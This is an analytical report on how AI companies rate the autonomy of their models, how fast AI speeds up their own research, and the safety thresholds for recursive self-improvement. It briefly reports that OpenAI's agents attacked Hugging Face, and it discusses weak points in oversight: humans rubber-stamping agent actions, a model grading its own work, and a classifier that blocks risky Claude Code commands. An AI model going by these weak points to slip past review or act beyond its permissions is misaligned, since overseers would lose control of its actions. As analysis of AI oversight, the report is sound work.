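People's work is also only one input to AI progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes making an AI company's staff five times faster from making its research five times faster. Experts disagree widely about how to convert one into the other. Anthropic's staff had put their productivity gain at about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed that making staff about five times faster would be enough to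 double progress, and doubted the fourfold figure.

### What METR found about speed

METR spent about 11 weeks studying the speed of Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR judged overall that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

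METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

That is more than Claude-led work could have contributed in August under the assumptions above. To produce a speed-up of 1.8 by itself, Claude-led work would have to make up at least 44% of working time and need no supervision. The share may have grown by October, but a simpler explanation is that much of the speed-up came from Claude's help with work that people still led. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI accelerated research mostly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions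 would soon matter more.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with it in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR attributed the gap between 1.7 and its own figure of 1.9 to newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

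METR also gave reasons to doubt its own number. The capabilities index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

### Can Claude grade its own work?

Anthropic had a practical reason to use Claude as the rater, since people would need a very long time to examine 15,000 tasks. One model describes the work and a separate one assigns its level, but both are versions of Claude and may make the same mistakes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

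The records could mislead any judge. An engineer's decisive idea may take up one sentence in a long log of an agent's work, so a judge may wrongly conclude that Claude led. OpenAI's token counts have the same problem. A judge could also underestimate Claude's role, because people in Slack may describe Claude's work as their own.

The headline figure also depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between close direction and a high-level request. Moving a tenth of the AL3 work across that line would change the figure by more than six percentage points. A sharp cutoff could also make progress look more sudden than it was. Suppose the judge counts a task as led when Claude does at least 80% of it. If Claude's part in a typical task grew from 70% to 85% over six months, that moderate improvement would move a large share of the work into AL4 almost at once.

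Human raters might also disagree with each other, as Stein and colleagues found. But Anthropic could ask staff to rate a sample of the tasks they did, ask outside raters to rate the same tasks from the same records, and publish how often each group agreed with Claude.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The index is better than a poll because it starts from records of actual work, but the gap between 12 times and roughly twice is a reason to have outsiders check any measurement a company makes of itself.

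Anthropic's reports can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. METR said the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers therefore can't correct Anthropic's figures by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

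METR's published conclusions are about speed, so they don't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work. Outsiders also can't easily check those conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a defense of the redactions by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it applies to much of what an outsider would want to know about automated AI research.

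### Extrapolating from February and August

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from two Anthropic figures only six months apart. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that something close to full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

The result depends heavily on the kind of line used to extrapolate. If the share grows by another 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead about half of the work in February 2027 and all of it around February 2028. If the odds of Claude leading a task instead multiply by about 35 every six months, as they did between February and August 2026, it will lead more than 90% in February 2027. Anthropic's data give little reason to prefer either method. The chart in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) goes back to August 2025, but the share was still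 below 1% in February 2026, so the earlier data reveal little about the shape of the later curve.

Both methods also treat the remaining tasks like those Claude already leads. They probably aren't, because staff are likely to hand over the easiest and safest tasks first. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering in a research project and still choose poor experiments. If the last tenth of the work consists of such choices, it could take longer than the rest. Even at 100%, the index would mean only that Claude led all the work while people supervised it, which is still AL4, not AL5.

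### A scale that monitors a risk

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from within the companies. When Anthropic introduced the index in September, governments and companies were debating whether to slow down, and Anthropic wrote that the public needed more information to consider this. It plans to publish the figures regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them. The case for publishing is good, because an imperfect public series is more useful than private numbers that nobody can criticize.

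Anthropic's index is meant for monitoring, so a rise should prompt people to check more closely whether the company is still in control. OpenAI, by contrast, celebrated reaching its intern milestone. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may see an AI that leads a quarter of a top laboratory's research as an excellent product. Managers inside the company could also start to treat a low share as a sign that a team is behind.

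The graphic in *When AI builds itself* has the same ambiguity. The Decoder described it as running from purely human programming through simple chatbots to systems that could eventually train themselves entirely. Without the text, it could easily pass for a product roadmap. The text describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes people far more productive while they keep control of the direction, or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic saw itself on the second path, where 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. It also called for a way to slow or pause development that other countries and companies could verify. A graphic consistent with that call might show the second path as a possible stopping point.

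A company can also distort a risk monitor without lying. Suppose Claude does a whole task alone and an engineer clicks "approve" without reading the result. The click could keep the task at AL4, and the company could report indefinitely that none of its work was fully autonomous. Anthropic's separate figures on oversight help somewhat, but they come from safety monitoring of agents' actions and don't show how carefully engineers review the research.

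The index could also rise during a slowdown in AI progress. Anthropic expects its September figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow progress. But even if it stopped training stronger models, its staff could keep finding more work for the current ones to lead, much as users seem to have done with Claude Code between model releases. A regulator who relied on the index might then wrongly conclude that the company had broken its promise to slow down.

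Epoch AI hoped its list would give companies a common vocabulary for their technical reports, and Anthropic thinks other laboratories could publish similar measurements. So far, the two companies that have used Epoch AI's work have measured different things. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research, while Anthropic rated how much of each task Claude did. To make companies' figures comparable, a common standard would have to specify the tasks, weights, raters and dates, and how to add new kinds of work without changing old results.

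OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes measuring progress by perplexity, which leaves out autonomy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. Companies could compare this number if they agreed on the test text, and removing people from the research would not improve it by itself. But perplexity doesn't show whether people still understand how the company built the model. For that, it would be more useful to know how many hours people spend checking AI-led work and how often they change it. OpenAI's figures on how often researchers intervene are closer to this than Anthropic's 26%.

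## One system placed on every scale, and milestones that are also danger thresholds

A researcher wants to know whether her speech recognition model makes fewer mistakes with spoken numbers after training on slower recordings. On Monday morning she gives a coding agent the data, three speeds to compare and a way to score the results. The agent writes the code, starts the training runs, restarts one that crashes overnight and delivers a table of results on Tuesday evening. She checks on it twice and once tells it to leave out a batch of recordings with faulty transcripts. A skilled engineer would also have needed about two days.

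The agent fits OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern almost perfectly. It is harder to place on the other scales.

### Where the agent belongs

One experiment gives little evidence of where the agent belongs on Google DeepMind's performance scale. The agent is Competent at this kind of work if it did the job at least as well as half of all engineers with the relevant skill. Its general level depends on how well it does most other cognitive tasks, and nobody has built a benchmark for that. The comparison group is also disputable, because the agent might be better than most engineers at running the experiment but better than few researchers at choosing one. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers describe such a mixture of levels in a model's documentation, which would be more useful here than a single number.

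On DeepMind's autonomy scale, the agent probably best fits Level 3, Collaborator, since both it and the researcher made decisions. But a Collaborator helps set the goals as an equal, and the researcher set them alone. One could argue for Level 2, because the agent began only when she asked, or for Level 4, because it led the work overnight while she only gave feedback.

The system fits most naturally at OpenAI's third level, Agents. It only just qualifies under Bloomberg's wording, because two days barely counts as "several". It could also be a Level 4 Innovator under the wording of OpenAI's internal document, since an experiment that leads to a better speech model aids in invention.

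The agent is easiest to place on Anthropic's scale. It belongs at the "collaborates" stage because it worked independently for hours but produced nothing that would have taken a team years.

On Epoch AI's scale, the agent is at AL3 because the researcher designed the experiment and made the decisions. If she had asked only whether slower recordings help, then approved the agent's design and results, the agent would have been at AL4. Anthropic's headline figure, the share of work that Claude leads, would include only the second version of the job.

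Changing one thing at a time shows what each scale measures. If the researcher gets a much better model and supervises it as before, the agent may rise on DeepMind's performance scale, but it stays at the same autonomy level and at AL3. If she instead keeps the old model, gives it a vague request and doesn't check on it until Wednesday, the agent rises on DeepMind's autonomy scale and on Epoch AI's. It has no new skills, though, and its results may be worse because nobody told it about the faulty transcripts. Neither change clearly counts as progress on OpenAI's five levels.

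### The AI scales compared

| Case | What it measures | Top stage | Date | Who judges success | Human supervision at the top | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's performance levels | Skill compared with people, and range of tasks | Superhuman | None | Nobody yet, for lack of a benchmark | A separate choice | None |
| DeepMind's autonomy levels | How person and AI divide the work | Agent | None | Nobody named | Not continuous, but the AI consults people | None, though the table lists risks |
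| OpenAI's five levels | Conversation, problem solving, action, invention, then scale of work | Organizations | None | OpenAI | Not specified | None |
| Anthropic's three stages | Help to a person, then independent work, then kind of output | Pioneers | 2027 | Nobody named | Not specified | None |
| Google's agentic era | Understanding, planning and supervised action | Universal assistant | None | Nobody named | Yes, loosely defined | None |
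| OpenAI's intern and researcher | Task length, then size of project | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI | Yes | None in the goal; a separate policy has one |
| Epoch AI's levels, in Anthropic's index | How much of a task AI does, and how closely people direct it | AL5, autonomous | None | Claude models | Little or none | None in the index; a separate policy covers the risk |

Only DeepMind's researchers fully separate skill from autonomy. This matters when a company wants to improve its models without supervising them less. The speech researcher's laboratory could record the better model as progress on DeepMind's performance scale without changing her role. OpenAI's list has no obvious place for that kind of progress between Agents and Innovators.

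It matters little if people disagree about whether the speech agent is a Collaborator or an Expert, because DeepMind's levels are descriptions without dates. A dispute over whether OpenAI has an automated AI researcher in March 2028 would matter much more, because the company has publicly announced that goal and will probably judge its own success.

Where a scale places "agent" also affects what people expect to come next. OpenAI puts agents in the middle, so independent action looks like a step toward AI that can invent things and do the work of whole organizations. DeepMind's researchers put the agent last and associate it with serious risks.

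None of the scales includes a condition for stopping. Morris and colleagues came close in 2023 when they suggested that an AGI benchmark could include items matched to the safety levels Anthropic had just published, which would connect stages of progress to specific risks and precautions. The companies instead put their conditions in separate safety policies, which list some of the abilities on the roadmaps as dangers.

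### OpenAI's researcher and its self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for self-improvement.

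A model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls, but it can continue development. In OpenAI's small November survey, nearly all the researchers preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer with a 2024 model. The survey question closely resembles the threshold, so the answers are some evidence that OpenAI has passed it, though they measure preference, not impact.

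A model reaches the Critical threshold when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI's early sign of this is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and its late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

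The automated AI researcher planned for March 2028 may or may not cross the Critical threshold. A system that delivers large projects as well as a good human researcher would meet the goal without being superhuman, and it might speed up research less than fivefold. The supervision OpenAI promises wouldn't keep the system below the threshold, because the threshold depends on what a model can do. A superhuman research agent would cross it even if people approved each of its projects.

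The late sign would also come very late. In OpenAI's example, a fivefold speed-up means a new generation about every four weeks. If "several months" means sixteen weeks, OpenAI would have produced four generations before it could be sure it should have stopped. It would therefore need the early sign to stop in time, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for giving no criterion for "superhuman", even though some models already exceed people at narrow tasks.

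OpenAI also lists "Long-range Autonomy" as an ability whose risks need more research. A model with this ability can carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it. Used harmlessly, the same ability would let an agent work for several days on a user's behalf, which is how Bloomberg described OpenAI's third level. The framework allows the company to argue that a misaligned model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously. As OpenAI progresses along its roadmap, that argument gradually stops applying, and the company has to rely on good alignment, monitoring or restricted access instead.

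The April 2025 text still seems to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, said the company would continue to use and develop that text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that a broader approach was needed, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. No replacement appears to have come out by the end of November, so the wording could still change well before March 2028.

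### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI has already applied the Critical label once, in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After the first signs of this in August, OpenAI kept many Astra training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them into more secure environments. It released the model in September with stronger safeguards.

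Reaching Critical therefore led to a partial stop and new precautions rather than a long halt. That is a fair reading of the framework, which allows development to continue once the safeguards are good enough. Self-improvement would be a harder case. A company can restrict customers' use of a model's hacking skills and still sell the rest of the model, but the dangerous use of an automated AI researcher is the one the company built it for.

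### Anthropic's stages and its research threshold

Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, from February 2026, defined one of the policy's thresholds, on AI research, as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified the definition in April because readers could take it to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported would easily meet the second definition but, by the company's own estimate, fall far short of the first.

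Neither reading is about autonomy. Claude could pioneer a new way to forecast floods without speeding up AI research, and so reach the 2027 stage without crossing the threshold. It could also cross the threshold while people led every project, because excellent assistance can also double the pace of AI research. The share of work that Claude leads is therefore a poor early warning for this threshold.

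Anthropic may already be close to this threshold. METR's estimates imply that AI alone had nearly doubled the pace by October 2026. But METR compared the pace with the period before October 2025, while the threshold uses the average for 2018 to 2024, so comparing the two numbers doesn't directly show how much remains.

Reaching the threshold now requires less of Anthropic than it once did. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2026 rewrite dropped a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July consists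 largely of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and rules for reports on risk, including outside review. So it seems that at the threshold the company mainly has to explain in public why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a breach of trust. Anthropic defends it by arguing that stopping on its own wouldn't make the world safer if competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He may be right that a promise the company won't keep is worse than an honest goal, but the company can more easily reinterpret a goal when it has a valuable model ready.

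### A watchful company or a conflicted one

On a charitable reading, a company building toward a danger is the most likely to see it coming. OpenAI wrote that it created its framework to help identify progress and plan what to do about it. The measurements behind the research intern help with that, and the company labelled Astra Critical despite wanting to sell it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it.

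The less charitable reading is that OpenAI would find it convenient to judge a system good enough to announce but not good enough to be dangerous. Suppose that in February 2028 it has a system that delivers whole research projects. If OpenAI calls the system an automated AI researcher, it has met its goal a month early, but if it calls the system a superhuman research scientist, it may have to halt. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject, though a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

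Some evidence suggests that such judgements are hard for outsiders to trust. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses these risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a culture that puts growth before safety, but no court has yet tested this allegation.

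Outside evaluators would reduce the conflict, but only if they examined self-improvement. The critic of OpenAI's red line points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator in the documentation for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since given four organizations, including METR, deep access to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks as studying alignment, monitoring and covert behavior. None of these tasks includes deciding whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI has kept the instruction to halt, but it alone decides when the instruction applies. Anthropic has given up its automatic stop, though METR has reviewed its claims about the risks of automated research.

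## Whether the milestones moved staff, computing power and products

OpenAI can decide for itself when it has an automated AI researcher, but that goal can affect the company long before then. The steering hypothesis is that after leaders name a milestone, the company shifts staff, computing power and products toward it. A change supports the hypothesis if it came after the milestone was named and the company gave the milestone as a reason. The hypothesis looks weaker if the company was already building agents before it had an autonomy scale, or if competitors without one did the same things at about the same time.

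The reasons companies give for their decisions are not fully reliable evidence. An executive who closes a product to save money may tell staff that the company is concentrating on its mission, and a goal that all the staff already know may never appear in a memo.

### Staff at OpenAI

The best evidence that a milestone moved staff is a March 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. Heaven wrote that OpenAI was "refocusing its research efforts" on the automated researcher, which would combine its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of how models work inside). Altman and Pachocki had set a date for this milestone five months earlier, and OpenAI gave the milestone as its reason for the change.

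The size of the change is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how many people moved or what they stopped doing. When Altman announced the dates in October 2025, he called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget, so much of the program was probably already working toward them. The Information described an automated researcher as something companies like OpenAI had wanted "for quite a while", so the dates may mainly have concentrated an existing effort.

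Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026 fits the idea that the company's research became narrower. He left after seven years, saying that he could no longer do the fundamental research he wanted to do there, on new learning algorithms. But competition to release better products could narrow research just as much as a goal with a deadline. Tworek also doesn't seem to object to automation, since his new company wants to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

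OpenAI has also closed teams and products, mostly for reasons that had little to do with a stage of autonomy.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Main reasons reported | Link to a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wound down its first robotics team | Too little robot data, and a more efficient path to AGI | AGI, but no stage of autonomy |
| March 2026 | Refocused its research | The automated researcher | Direct |
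| March 2026 | Closed Sora, its video app | Computing shortage, cost, weak demand | Indirect, through a new focus on agents |
| November 2026 | Disbanded its second robotics team | General models can control robots | None stated |

At first glance, Sora's closure fits the hypothesis. Sora was a tool-like product because it turned a written prompt into a short video and then stopped. OpenAI announced the closure four days after Heaven's article. Altman told staff that the company "is focusing its efforts on AI agents" and a new model, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in The Week's *OpenAI*.

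But the other reasons for closing Sora were at least as strong. By some estimates, a ten-second Sora video cost 2,000 times as much as a text answer. Jacobs, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, reported that the app's growing demand for computing power had left other research teams with less. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* quoted Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, blaming "a lack of compute", and suggested that the app's collapse in the download charts was probably the deciding factor. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) also listed legal risk, a possible stock market listing and pressure from Anthropic. Closing a popular, profitable video app to free computers for the automated researcher would have been much better evidence that the milestones steered OpenAI's decisions.

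OpenAI's next moves also fit a shortage of money and computers better than a plan to replace tools with agents. The Sora researchers moved to world models instead of coding agents. In the week it closed Sora, OpenAI also made its shopping feature less autonomous by having it help people browse products instead of handling purchases for them. By October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* was reporting on Sora's possible return.

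Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, gave staff a more ordinary reason for combining products. In a memo quoted by Thurrott, she said the company had spread itself across "too many apps and stacks", which slowed it down and hurt quality. The planned "superapp" would combine ChatGPT with the Codex coding agent and a web browser. OpenAI also changed Simo's title from CEO of applications to CEO of AGI deployment. The new title sounds closer to the company's mission, but it doesn't show that anyone's work changed.

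Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the robotics researchers joined the main research team in November because general models such as GPT-6 Astra had turned out to control robots surprisingly well. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter. The 2020 closure is more revealing because in that case the pursuit of AGI moved people away from systems that act. Robots act in the world, so OpenAI was working on a kind of agent years before it drew up its five levels. It gave up that work partly because it saw a faster path to AGI through other methods. The language models it concentrated on instead led to ChatGPT, which at first only answered questions.

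### Staff at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has changed at least as much as OpenAI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August employees were directing agents that worked about six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

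The work left to staff also changed. Even employees outside the technical departments would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff started building ways to monitor agents, which Anthropic calls "meta-work". Hiring managers now put more emphasis on candidates' autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise.

The managers made these changes after Anthropic released its three-stage graphic in February 2025, but they did so because Claude could write code and find bugs. Those abilities would have affected their hiring even without the graphic.

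Companies with no AGI roadmap also seem to have reorganized their staff around AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it. These are Anthropic's customers, so they probably like AI more than most companies do. A roadmap may also have shaped the products they bought, so a milestone at Anthropic could have affected their staffing even if their managers had never heard of it. Still, their experience suggests that useful agents are enough to make a company reorganize.

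Google doesn't seem to have published comparable staff figures. It doesn't number its levels, but it reportedly moved people from Mariner to a newer web agent, and it is merging Jules into a larger agent platform. This weakens the case that numbered scales in particular drive such changes, though Google's talk of an "agentic era" may have had a similar effect inside the company.

### Computing power

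In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. A figure for one month can't show whether the number changed after a milestone. Anthropic says it is delegating more of AI development because doing so speeds up the work.

Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. If the total includes AI-driven research, that research could have used at most about half of it, because 12% of a larger share would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* noted that the figures are conservative, since Anthropic classed computing power as capability work when it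 served safety and capability equally.

None of this evidence distinguishes work on agents from work on tools. A safety team could use its 6% to build a tool that explains suspicious code to people, or an agent that blocks the code by itself. To test the steering hypothesis, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic divided its computing power between tools and agents before and after February 2025.

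OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August 2026. It reported that in the following week, the allocation of graphics processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out the relative sizes. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the restriction:

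- They lost 59.2 units, and other models gained about 85% of that, or 50.3 units.
- A gain of 50.3 units was a rise of 17.2%, so the other models had started with about 293.
- The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384, or by roughly 2%.

Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total computing power before the restriction, and within a week OpenAI had found other uses for most of what they lost. OpenAI reported that researchers had also described redirecting computing power in this way. Leaders could evidently shift computing power toward a milestone quickly, without waiting for new data centers.

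The episode reveals much less about whether the milestones moved computing power. A security restriction caused the shift, and OpenAI moved computing power from one class of model to others without saying what those others were for, so they could also have been training to work as agents. The allocation before the shift was also unusual, because most of the Astra-class computing power in the preceding weeks had gone to testing safety and security improvements.

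*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, including computers, and how researchers divide their time. If capital's share had risen sharply at OpenAI after October 2025 but not at its competitors, the dated goal would be a plausible cause. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expects researchers soon to spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring them, according to The Information. That would be a large change in how OpenAI pays for research, but his forecast doesn't show what caused it.

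Companies currently choose which of these numbers to publish, so outsiders cannot compare their allocations before and after a milestone. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

### A new default in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a mode in which Claude decides which actions to approve, under automatic safeguards, so that users don't have to approve each one. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers at first had to turn it on themselves. In late October, Anthropic began to make it the default in most Claude apps.

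In auto mode, a classifier checks each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude can then try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode gave the same models more autonomy because people no longer approved each step.

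Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change mainly on safety grounds. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many weren't reading them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers also caught fewer as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

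The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on her own company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The fall from 17% to 5% is still convincing, because people who have approved fifty harmless commands tend to approve the next one. The older approval system probably gave people less control than it seemed to.

Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. People seem to exercise judgment when a decision is worth their attention. A company that wanted to keep them involved could instead ask them about plans and leave routine commands to the classifier.

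Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention collaborating, pioneering or any other roadmap stage. It cites safety and the benefit of letting models work for hours without interruption. Business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that almost everyone at Anthropic was using auto mode before it became the default.

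OpenAI's Codex also had an automatic review mode by July 2026, so both companies were moving approval from people to software. The simplest explanation for Anthropic's new default is that frequent approval requests annoyed users and protected them poorly. A roadmap may have made Anthropic more willing to solve that problem by removing the requests, but its published reasons would have been enough without one.

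OpenAI's agents fit the steering hypothesis a little better, since the company released Operator and ChatGPT agent within about a year of naming Agents as its third level. But Google had shown Mariner before Operator came out. OpenAI also used scarce computing power on the Sora app, which it launched in September 2025, fourteen months after it showed staff the five levels. Google also kept adding products that wait for a request, such as Ask YouTube and Google Pics. If the roadmaps moved these companies away from tools, the effect was rather weak.

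### Did users choose to delegate?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, offers some evidence about demand. It distinguishes automation, in which people hand tasks over to Claude, from augmentation, in which they work on tasks with it. The first edition, from February 2025, found that people used AI more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

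The share of use that was automated depended heavily on the product. In a study of software work, Anthropic classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation. In its September 2025 report, it found automation in 77% of business uses through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software call Claude, compared with about half of uses on the Claude.ai website. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that collaboration had risen to just over half of uses on the website, while automation still dominated the programming interface.

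Those results don't clearly show a general move toward delegation. People collaborated slightly more in chat while work moved to products built for delegation. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 coding was moving from the website to the programming interface, where Claude Code made up a growing share. The overall balance could therefore shift toward automation even if nobody delegated more within any one product.

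In the June 2026 edition, still the latest in November, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and scored 0.37 points higher on average. Differences in the kind of work explained about a third of the gap, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code even for the same tasks. For a blog post or article, a typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session had one human prompt.

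Better models don't fully explain the gap either. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet model, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the underlying model. But people may choose Claude Code because they already want to delegate, so the comparison can't show how much the product itself changed their behavior.

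If a product changes how much work people delegate to AI, the company that sells it can create some of the demand it later cites. Suppose a publisher's staff move from chat to Claude Code because their employer bought it, and they start requesting whole articles with one prompt. Anthropic would see more delegation in its data, but the staff might have preferred to keep working through drafts with Claude.

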